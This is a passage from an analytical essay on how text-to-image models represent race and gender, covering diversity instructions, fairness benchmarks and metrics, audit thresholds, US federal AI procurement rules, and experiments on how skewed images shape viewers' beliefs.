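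The diversity instruction lowered accuracy in showing which racial group was largest by about 5 points. This drop is more serious than it sounds because the scoring is generous. A picture gets credit for each of the seven groups if it matches the record on whether that group was the largest. If the record lists one largest group and the picture shows a different one, the other five groups still match, so the picture scores 71%.

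By a rough calculation, which assumes that every picture has a single largest group, DALL-E 3 got that group right in about a third of its pictures without the instruction and about a sixth with it. The instruction would have halved the number of correct pictures, but most were wrong even without it.

Some of the surplus groups are probably labelling errors. As described earlier, FairFace disagreed with human viewers on the race of about a fifth of generated faces. At that rate, it would label everyone correctly in only about 11% of pictures of ten white people. These errors affect every row of the table, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the values themselves.

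Wan and colleagues report that diversity instructions raised the divergence from real diversity by 181.66% on average. Most of this relative increase comes from the gender results, because DALL-E 3's gender divergence was initially small. For race alone, the two instructions raised divergence by 50% and 63%. The gender figures are also less trustworthy, since one row of results is identical for the two image models, which looks like a copying error.

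Increasing diversity did not always reduce accuracy. The instructions increased the number of racial groups for 54.7% of the race entries, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those cases. Many of the real groups were mixed, with an average of 2.3 races in the record, so adding people of another race can make a too-uniform picture more accurate.

The experiment measures how much accuracy falls when the same words are added to every prompt. Google had similarly tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for exceptions. The fall in accuracy doesn't show that DALL-E 3 lacked historical knowledge, because a picture of the Founding Fathers can't be accurate if it follows an instruction to draw them "from diverse racial groups".

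### Adding facts to the prompt

Wan and colleagues proposed keeping the diversity instruction but also giving the image model historical facts. A language model works out the racial makeup of the group being depicted, either from its training or from retrieved Wikipedia passages, and turns it into an instruction for the picture. With the Wikipedia passages, DALL-E 3 was more accurate than with no diversity instruction.

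The researchers also had a language model reason step by step without being told to look for facts. They consider this a failure, because the model could correctly state that only men took part in an event and still include women in its plan. But for race, step-by-step reasoning recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, so retrieving facts improved on this alternative, which takes fairly little work, by less than it improved on the bare instruction.

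The Wikipedia method also had an advantage in this test because it used the same encyclopedia and the same kind of search queries that had produced the benchmark's answers. If Wikipedia doesn't mention the Black soldiers in a regiment, the benchmark's answers and the picture will probably both leave them out, and the benchmark will count the picture as accurate. A fairer test would take its answers from historians or muster rolls.

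### Facts for some prompts, equal shares for others

Looking up facts helps when a prompt refers to particular people, but most prompts don't. With their benchmark Fact-or-Fair, Huang and colleagues tried to separate prompts that call for facts from those that call for diversity. The benchmark uses 19 American statistics, such as the poverty rate, voter turnout, the crime rate and life expectancy, and includes questions about the groups with the highest and lowest values for each.

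An "objective" prompt defines the statistic and requests a portrait of a person representing, for example, the highest poverty rate. The picture is correct if it shows someone from the racial group with that rate. A "subjective" prompt describes an everyday situation, such as someone "most likely to engage in shoplifting in a supermarket". For these prompts, the model should favour no group, on the principle that a group's average should not decide how we see an individual.

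The researchers measured diversity with entropy, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0, when every picture shows the same group, to 1, when all groups have equal shares. Call this evenness, E. Their fairness score F combines it with a measure K of how similar the racial mix is for "highest" and "lowest" prompts:

F = E + K − E × K

When the two mixes are identical, K and F are both 1, whatever the evenness. A model that drew only white people for every prompt would therefore get a perfect fairness score. Huang and colleagues accept this because such a model doesn't associate any group with good or bad outcomes. But its images would be far from evenly split between groups, so evenness is the better guide to diversity.

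| Race results, in % | Accuracy, objective prompts | Evenness, objective prompts | Evenness, subjective prompts | Fairness, subjective prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 25.4 | 55.5 | 55.3 | 76.0 |
| DALL-E 3 | 30.3 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 84.9 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 22.5 | 46.0 | 39.8 | 74.4 |
| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 23.5 | 68.7 | 57.4 | 70.3 |

The last figure for FLUX is a correction. The paper prints 30.36 and discusses FLUX's steep fall in fairness, but its own formula gives 70.3. The paper also gives 30.36 as FLUX's score on a different measure, so someone probably copied it into the wrong place.

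Random guessing among four groups would be right 25% of the time, and only DALL-E 3 did noticeably better. The four models, all released before 2025, did not produce very diverse pictures either. All of them were less even on the subjective prompts, for which the benchmark's target is equal shares. With only 20 pictures per prompt, chance alone would lower measured evenness by about 5 points, but SDXL-Turbo scored 39.8, roughly what a model would score if 86% of its pictures showed one group.

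### The limit on being accurate and even

Huang and colleagues also proved that a model can't score highly on both accuracy and evenness for the same prompt. Suppose there are k groups and a share a of the pictures shows the correct one. The other pictures, a share of 1 − a, show the remaining k − 1 groups. Entropy is highest when those groups split the remainder equally, with (1 − a)/(k − 1) each. Putting these shares into the entropy formula gives the greatest possible evenness:

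E_max = −[a ln a + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / ln k

With four groups and an accuracy of 50%, the correct group has half the pictures and the others have a sixth each. The two terms in the bracket are 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.347 and 0.5 × ln(1/6) = −0.896. Their sum is −1.243. Reversing the sign and dividing by ln 4 (1.386) gives an evenness of about 0.90.

A model can thus be right half the time and lose only a tenth of the maximum evenness. Beyond that, the highest possible evenness falls quickly, to 0.52 at 80% accuracy and zero at 100%.

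Below 25% accuracy, accuracy and diversity don't conflict, because raising accuracy towards 25% allows more evenness. SDXL-Turbo and FLUX were both in this range. Midjourney, at 25.4% accuracy, could have had an evenness of almost 1 but scored 0.56. All four models could have become much more diverse without losing accuracy, so the trade-off doesn't explain their poor results.

The proof is correct, but it depends on defining accuracy as picking the single group with the highest or lowest rate. The following example of an invented country shows how different that definition is from drawing a population accurately.

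| Invented figures, in % | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 60 | 13 | 20 | 7 |
| Poverty rate | 8 | 18 | 17 | 10 |
| Share of poor people | 43 | 21 | 30 | 6 |

Black people have the highest poverty rate, but most poor people are not Black. A model that drew poor people in their true racial proportions would score 21% for accuracy, which is worse than guessing, and 0.88 for evenness. Its accuracy would rise to 100% if it made every poor person Black, even though the total variation distance from the real poor population would then be 0.79.

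One can defend the scoring because the objective prompt asks which group has the highest rate, and that question has only one answer. But the result then applies only to questions of that kind. If accuracy means matching the true shares, a perfectly accurate model's pictures are as even as the real group. Their evenness would be 0.88 for these poor people and zero for an all-white regiment, so accuracy and diversity conflict badly in pictures of the regiment and hardly at all in pictures of the poor.

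### Whether the two kinds of prompt can be told apart

The distinction between objective and subjective works better for text. For a subjective text question, Huang and colleagues describe four people by name, age, sex and race, and ask something such as which of them is least likely to have been involved in a shoplifting incident. A group's crime rate can't answer that question. Language models mostly chose close to evenly, but when the researchers first told them which race had the highest rate for a statistic, the models picked a person of that race 44 to 53% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

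For image models, the researchers left the four people out of the prompts, because extra details in a prompt tend to end up in the picture. One of the remaining prompts asks for "a person representing the highest crime rate", and the other for someone "most likely to engage in shoplifting". Under the benchmark, the correct answer is one race for the first and an even mix for the second. Yet both prompts ask for a single person to represent crime, and if anything, "most likely" makes the second sound more like a question about probabilities. A model that treated the two prompts alike would fail one of them, and it isn't obvious why it should treat them differently.

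The argument about individuals is also weaker when a picture doesn't show a real person. No real person is being accused of theft, so the reason for avoiding a racial pattern has to be its effect on people who see the pictures. That reason applies equally to the objective prompt.

The classification is debatable for other topics too. A portrait of someone "least at risk of severe illness or death from COVID-19" counts as subjective, yet a health agency preparing a leaflet might want its pictures to reflect who is at risk. The supposedly factual answer about crime comes from FBI data, so it depends on the disputed police records described earlier.

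Developers can more usefully ask whether a prompt refers to particular people whose appearance can be checked. "The signers of the Declaration of Independence" does, unlike "a doctor" or "a person representing the highest poverty rate", since a poverty rate describes a group. When a prompt leaves people's appearance open, the developer has to choose a target or let the user choose one.

### US rules for AI that federal agencies buy

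President Trump later cited pictures like Gemini's to justify federal policy. In a July 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he wrote that "one major AI model" had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. He attributed this to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the order defines to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

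Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when users want factual information, to prioritise historical accuracy and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

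The order covers models that generate "natural-language responses", so its purchasing rule doesn't directly bind image generators, even though pictures are its leading example. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) contains the budget office's instructions for carrying out the order. In its one sentence on image generators, Vought says that agencies buying image or voice tools should use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request.

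Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies for language models. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for the hidden instructions that steer a model, its content filters and the results of bias tests. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

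The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, then wrote a softer version of the order into a contract clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The order had asked for "historical accuracy", but the clause omits the word "historical". The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time.

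According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies to chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature. It may therefore cover an image tool inside a chatbot, as Gemini's was, but probably not a stand-alone generator. GSA still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking.

The order itself was still in force in late October 2026. On 20 October, the Pentagon told its purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

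The argument for Trump's order is that the government should not spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Trump presented it as a rule for government purchases, and wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. The Gemini pictures support his concern about accuracy, since Google called them inaccurate.

Critics mostly object to the vagueness of the rules. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, to the removal of the principles from most of the GSA clause. She called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias, but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared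 that officials could use the phrase to reject content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left some room for political pressure on vendors, though less than the drafts had.

Technology companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, also criticised the draft clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Merve Hickok (2026), by contrast, considers the budget office's memo too lenient because vendors can evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny.

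None of these rules specifies a baseline for accuracy, which hardly matters for pictures of the Founding Fathers but does matter for a prompt like "a doctor". Someone who types "a doctor" probably isn't seeking factual information, in which case the truth-seeking principle wouldn't apply.

The neutrality principle might apply if a developer told the model to vary the race of doctors. But the order lets vendors satisfy this principle by disclosing their instructions to the model, so a developer could perhaps keep a diversity instruction by publishing it. The principle also covers only intentional judgments. A model that drew too many white doctors because its training pictures contained too many would not violate the principle, even if its pictures matched the real profession less closely than those of a model with a diversity instruction.

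## Setting a target on purpose, and what skewed pictures do to viewers

Nizam and Davis built a system that lets users choose the mix of people in generated pictures. It takes an ordinary prompt and a target, which can be equal shares for every group, figures for the United States or the world, or any shares the user chooses. In their experiments, they used world figures by default where these existed.

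### From a declared target to a set of pictures

OpenAI's language model GPT-4o lists racial groups and gives each group's share, along with sources and a confidence score. For doctors, one example gives 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. The system then writes a prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the pictures among the prompts. For 50 doctors, rounding gives 28, 10, 3 and 10, one too many, so the system drops one. The method doesn't change the image model, so it works with any generator that accepts text.

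The system keeps a record of the target and its sources, so other people can check what the user asked for. But Nizam and Davis acknowledge that the figures may be wrong, and a language model's confidence score is weak evidence that the figures are right. The example for doctors also lacks a separate share for Latinos, and it isn't clear what a generator should draw for "other".

For prompts with no suitable statistics, such as "a smiling person" or "a person suspected of a crime", the system switches to equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, or about 16.7% each. Nizam and Davis rejected arrest records and poverty rates as targets because these figures reflect things such as where the police patrol.

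The prompts specify race because official statistics are reported by race, but skin tone is measured in the generated images because, unlike race, it is visible in a picture.

The audit adds up the squared gaps between the shares p in the pictures and the target shares q:

error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

For most results, Nizam and Davis combined the six skin types into light, medium and dark. If the target is a third of each and the pictures are 50% light, 30% medium and 20% dark, the error, the sum of the squared gaps from the target, is 0.047. Unlike total variation distance, squaring gives one large gap more weight than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

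### What happened to the pictures

They tested 36 prompts, 30 of which named occupations of high, moderate or low prestige. For each prompt, they generated 50 pictures without a target and 50 more for each target they tried. The main model was Realistic Vision 5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion adapted for photorealistic pictures. They repeated the occupation test on SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 2. All four models predate 2025.

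Without a target, 69% of Realistic Vision's pictures of high-status workers showed people with the second-lightest skin type, and under 2% showed people with either of the two darkest. The two darkest types made up more than 48% of its pictures of people in low-status jobs. When the target was equal shares for each race, the second-lightest type fell to 27% of the high-status pictures and the two darkest rose to 30%.

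| Average error, measured from equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin | No target | Equal racial shares |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

The user asked for equal shares of races, but the table's errors are calculated against equal shares of skin tones, so they don't measure distance from the user's target. Suppose a generator followed a four-race target perfectly, drawing every white doctor with light skin, every Black doctor with dark skin and everyone else with medium skin. Half the pictures would then show medium skin, and the error would be 0.042 instead of zero. The low errors show that the pictures became more varied in skin tone, but not that the racial shares were right.

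The scale of the errors is doubtful too. By the published formula, pictures with at least 69% light skin and under 2% dark skin must have an error of 0.227 or more, yet the paper gives 0.179 for high-status jobs. Halving the sum, as the usual formula for sample variance does with three groups, would explain the difference. Halving wouldn't affect the percentage improvements, but it could affect the paper's comparison with other methods. Nizam and Davis report an average error 65% lower than Fair Diffusion's, the best of three alternatives. If they halved their own errors and not Fair Diffusion's, their average error was really about 30% lower.

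A second alternative, EntiGen, produced more skewed pictures than no intervention did. Of its pictures of low-status workers, 93% showed dark skin. Nizam and Davis explain that words for dark skin change the pictures a lot while words for light skin have little effect, probably because captions in the training data seldom mention light skin. Their own method limits this problem by fixing how many pictures each group gets.

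They also tried a target halfway between GPT-4o's figures and equal shares. For the doctors above, it would be about 40% white and 15% Black. In high-status jobs, this target gave 48% light, 26% medium and 26% dark skin. For the prompts without statistics, including the two about crime, the target was equal shares of skin types, and each type came within about 2 percentage points of it.

The same control can be used for other purposes. With a target of 80% Black people, 86% of the pictures showed people with the darkest skin type, and a user could just as easily ask for no Black people. Nizam and Davis acknowledge this risk. They did not test whether naming a race also changes the clothes, setting or expression in a picture, which would matter a lot if the purpose is to avoid stereotypes.

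### Equal shares of which groups

In this system, the language model writes the list of groups, so it also determines how large an equal share is. For the doctors above, each of the four groups would get 25%. If the list instead used the seven categories of the face classifier FairFace (white, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian), white people would get about 14%.

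The next table compares the seven-category target with one that has only white, Black, Asian and Latino. The four-category target counts Middle Eastern people as white and combines FairFace's three Asian categories into one.

| Equal shares, in % | Four categories | Seven categories, combined into four |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 29 |
| Black | 25 | 14 |
| Asian | 25 | 43 |
| Latino | 25 | 14 |

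The total variation distance between the two equal-share targets is 0.21, so a developer could meet one exactly and still fall well short of the other. Neither list is neutral. The four-category list gives all of Asia, with more than half the world's people, the same share as Latinos, while the seven-category list gives it three times the Latino share.

### Combinations of groups

A set of pictures can have equal shares of every race and every gender and still leave out some combinations of the two. If 50 of 100 pictures show white men and the other 50 show Black women, race and gender are both evenly split, but there are no Black men or white women.

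Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, adapted a measure from search engines to catch such cases. They apply many rules to the generated pictures and to a reference set, and report the largest gap:

MPR = max |average of c in the pictures − average of c in the reference|

Here c is a rule that turns a picture into a number. One rule might give +1 to a Black man or a white woman and −1 to anyone else. The pictures in the example average −1 under this rule, and a reference set with equal numbers of all four combinations of race and gender averages 0, so the gap is 1. A rule based only on race, or only on gender, would show no gap.

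The auditor decides how many traits a rule may combine. Combining more traits reveals more gaps but requires more pictures. Seven races, two genders and two age bands make 28 combinations, so even a perfectly balanced set of 1,000 pictures would have only about 36 of each. Unlike total variation distance, the measure also identifies the rule with the largest gap. For Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of a "thug", that rule used the categories male, old and Black.

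Jung and colleagues compared several ways to correct a model's pictures of workers. Fair Diffusion, set to balance gender, cut the gender score from 1.18 to 0.27, but the score for gender, age and race together fell only from 1.89 to 1.32. Jung and colleagues cut the combined score to 0.25 by training the model further with their measure as the goal.

Correcting one trait can also make another more skewed. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) balanced eight traits, one at a time, in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of 26 occupations. Other traits became more skewed in over 29% of cases. The paper also found that most of the South Asian athletes generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 were men, so adding ethnic variety could reduce the share of women.

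The measure for combinations still needs a reference distribution. Jung and colleagues show this with a prompt for a programmer of ENIAC, an early computer whose six programmers were all women. They compared the generated pictures with equal shares of men and women, and then with the top 100 Google image results. Fair Diffusion reduced the distance from equal shares from 0.40 to 0.03, but its pictures were still 0.32 from the search results. The search results weren't very accurate either. Judging from the scores, at most about 80% of the people in them were women.

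### Naming a target and setting a pass mark

An auditor who names a target hasn't yet said how close the results must come to it. Smith and colleagues call a target on its own "target fairness" and a target with a limit on the permitted gap "threshold fairness". In their survey, they name only two clear examples of threshold fairness. Three more works, including that of Jung and colleagues, come close but set no limit. Such limits are therefore uncommon, but we can't tell how uncommon because Smith and colleagues give no total for either kind.

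Smith and colleagues don't think every audit needs a pass threshold. A target is enough for exploring a model or comparing it with others, but someone who claims that a model is fair, or fit for release, should set a threshold in advance and allow for errors in sampling and labelling. The distinction can be hard to apply, and they list Naik and Nushi's audit, which has a five-point band around the American labour figures, as target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another.

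One of the two clear examples comes from TikTok staff. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets equal shares as the target for two genders and for five bands of skin tone. It takes its pass mark from the four-fifths rule in American employment practice, which treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80% of another group's.

They use the rule in two ways. No group's share may differ from its target by more than a fifth of that target, so each skin-tone band must have between 16% and 24% of the pictures. They also add up the gaps for all groups and divide by the largest possible total, and the result must be below 0.2.

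They tested nine models, all released before 2025, with 100 pictures for each prompt. Every model missed the overall limit. Skin-tone scores ranged from 0.435 for Openjourney 4 to 0.806 for Realistic Vision 6.0. DALL-E 3 had the best gender score, at 0.360.

A model could pass the overall limit and still nearly leave out a group. If 5% of the people had the darkest skin and the other four bands split the rest equally, the score would be 0.19, which passes, even though people with the darkest skin would have only a quarter of their target share. The limit for single groups would fail this model, but it is looser than the four-fifths rule it comes from. Groups at 16% and 24% both pass, although 16 is only two-thirds of 24.

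The limit for single groups also needs a larger sample. With 100 pictures from a perfectly balanced generator, any given band's share would fall outside 16% to 24% about a quarter of the time. An auditor who enforced that limit on each prompt would fail many good models by chance.

Shukla and colleagues stop adjusting the pictures once a weighted distance from the user's target falls below 0.35, a value they chose by experiment. They measure distance differently from Jin, so the two limits can't be compared directly. Neither group based its limit on evidence about how large a gap does harm.

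Jin and colleagues present their rule as a research benchmark, not as a condition for releasing TikTok's products. Google's stated aim of having Gemini show a range of people came closer to a product standard. But Google didn't say what share of the people shown should come from each group, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini meets that aim.

### Crime news with different shares of Black suspects

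Evidence about how pictures affect viewers could help someone choose a target or decide how far the pictures may depart from it. For race, much of that evidence comes from studies of television news. Travis Dixon and his colleagues counted the suspects shown on Los Angeles television news, then ran experiments that varied the suspects' racial mix.

The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Focus of TV news on black lawbreakers creates stereotypes for viewers* describes an experiment in which researchers edited a 20-minute local newscast into four versions and assigned 148 students, most of them white, to watch one each. The suspects in the murder stories were mostly Black in one version, mostly white in another and not identified by race in a third. The fourth version had no crime stories. Each suspect's photograph was on screen for three seconds.

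*Priming Crime and Activating Blackness* (Dixon and Azocar, 2007) reports that students who saw mostly Black suspects were more likely than those who saw no crime to hold a later suspect culpable, even though that suspect's race was not identified. The effect was stronger among people who watched a lot of news. *Understanding How the Internet and Social Media Accelerate Racial Stereotyping* (Dixon, 2017) reviews this and similar experiments and reports that none of the effects appeared when most of the suspects were white.

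This is weak evidence that the racial mix matters. The reported difference is between mostly Black suspects and no crime, so it combines the effect of race with the effect of watching stories about murder. The study found no effect with white suspects, which helps separate the two, but with only about 37 students for each version, it could easily have missed one.

Heavy news viewers who saw suspects whose race was not identified were more likely to support the death penalty than heavy viewers who saw no crime. Dixon argues that such viewers assume the suspect is Black. A generator that masks every criminal, as some models do with terrorists, might therefore leave the stereotype in place.

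In another experiment, described in The Society Pages (2014), psychologists Rebecca Hetey and Jennifer Eberhardt showed 80 mugshots to 62 white commuters in California. Black people made up 25% of the photographs in one version and 45% in the other. The researchers then offered the commuters a petition against the state's three-strikes law, which imposes long sentences on repeat offenders. Those who had seen more Black faces were less willing to sign.

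If viewers respond to the share of Black faces itself, accurate pictures can affect them too. About half of state prisoners convicted of robbery are Black, so an accurate set of pictures of them would have a higher share of Black faces than the 45% version. An auditor who compared those pictures with prison records would find nothing wrong, but the pictures might still make viewers more punitive.

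### Image searches and beliefs about jobs

Research on pictures of workers mostly concerns gender. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) asked Americans to estimate the percentage of women in various jobs. Two weeks later, they showed the same people search results with altered shares of women and asked again.

People's second estimates depended mostly on their first ones. The share of women in the search results had a coefficient of 0.07 (standard error 0.024), so going from no women to all women would raise the average estimate by about 7 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 12 points. The researchers asked for the estimate straight after showing the pictures, so they couldn't tell how long the effect lasted.

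Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, recruited 450 people from across the United States, 423 of whom finished the task. People in one group each searched Google Images for 22 occupations, people in another each searched Google News for written descriptions of 22 occupations, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All three groups then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women.

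The people who had searched for images had stronger gender associations than the other groups, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 (no association with either gender) to 1. Three days later, they still showed more bias than the text group. The experiment shows that pictures affect people differently from text, but it can't show what a different mix of pictures would have done, because everyone in the image group used Google's ordinary results.

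On average, those results were close to the official figures. For 685 occupations, Guilbeault and colleagues' measure works out to about 57.5% men in the pictures and 54% in the labour statistics. A small average error can hide larger errors for single jobs, but the comparison suggests that pictures could strengthen associations without being very inaccurate.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* reports a related experiment with 459 people, in which searching for pictures of occupations also affected hiring preferences by strengthening biases about age and gender. The effect on hiring matters because a change in someone's estimate of a percentage may do little harm by itself.

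### Generated pictures and accurate pictures

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which were of white men. The participants became more inclined to think of white men in that role. A comparison group saw abstract fractal patterns instead. The experiment shows that generated pictures can change people's judgements, but it can't separate the effect of race from that of gender because most of the pictured managers were both white and male.

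In other experiments in the same work, people looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sad. Participants called 49.9% of all the groups sad at first, and 56.3% while working with an AI system that leaned towards "sad". Working with an accurate system improved their judgements. This supports accurate output where a question has a right answer, although judging an expression is very different from deciding who looks like a doctor.

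None of these experiments compares accurate pictures with pictures that show groups in equal shares. Kay and colleagues describe three options for a search engine (exaggerate stereotypes, match reality or balance the genders) but did not test them against one another. For a job in which 10% of workers are women, their coefficient suggests that balanced pictures, with 40 percentage points more women than accurate ones, would raise people's estimates of women's share by roughly 3 points.

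Nobody knows whether race works the same way, but if it does, raising the Black share of pictured lawyers from 5% to 25% would raise estimates by about 1.4 points. Years of seeing such pictures might have a larger effect, as cultivation theory predicts. According to this theory, which began with research on television, people who see more of a distorted portrayal come to believe more of it.

### The argument over equal shares

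The best reason to want equal shares is probably what people see when they make only a few pictures. A child who asked for six pictures of lawyers would see no Black lawyer 18% of the time if four groups had equal shares, compared with about 74% if the pictures matched the real profession. A career can seem more open to a child who has seen someone like herself in it, and Kay and colleagues cite research finding that people's expectations of their own abilities influence their choice of career.

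Even this benefit depends on the list of groups. With seven categories, the chance of seeing no Black lawyer in six pictures rises to 40%.

Equal shares also work where records are missing or disputed. A developer can apply them to "a thug" or "a person suspected of a crime" without treating arrest figures as a guide to who commits crimes. The developer also doesn't have to choose between figures for federal and state prisons, or for a city and its suburbs. Equal shares don't reproduce past exclusion from a profession in new pictures.

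The usual objection is that equal shares misrepresent the world. People who see an even mix of lawyers won't learn that few American lawyers are Black, and might conclude that exclusion from the profession is over. This objection matters most when someone wants information, such as for a talk about who works in law, and less for an advertisement or a story. In the experiment by Kay and colleagues, the initial estimates were already fairly accurate, so balanced pictures of a mostly male job would have made many estimates slightly worse.

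Users may not like the results either. In a study by Kay and colleagues, people rated search results higher when the gender balance matched what they expected. The researchers thought these preferences might change as people got used to more balanced pictures, but had no long-term data.

Equal shares can overrepresent some groups in unflattering roles. White, Black and Hispanic people together make up about 87% of state prisoners, and everyone else, including Asian people, makes up the other 13%. If a generator split its images of prisoners equally among white, Black, Asian and Latino people, 25% would show Asian people, nearly double that 13%. The split would lower the Black share, as intended, but Asian people might reasonably object.

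Smith and colleagues add that a model can reach a numerical target and still serve a group badly. Kay and colleagues found an example in search results, where people in jobs unusual for their gender tended to look less professional. They called this the "sexy construction worker problem". A developer who added more pictures like these would get closer to the target but also spread the stereotype.

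These objections mostly concern particular uses, which is a reason to let users declare a target, as Nizam and Davis do. Declaring a target works well for a designer who knows what their leaflet is for. But most people who type "a doctor" will probably never open a menu of targets, so the developer's default will still determine what they see.
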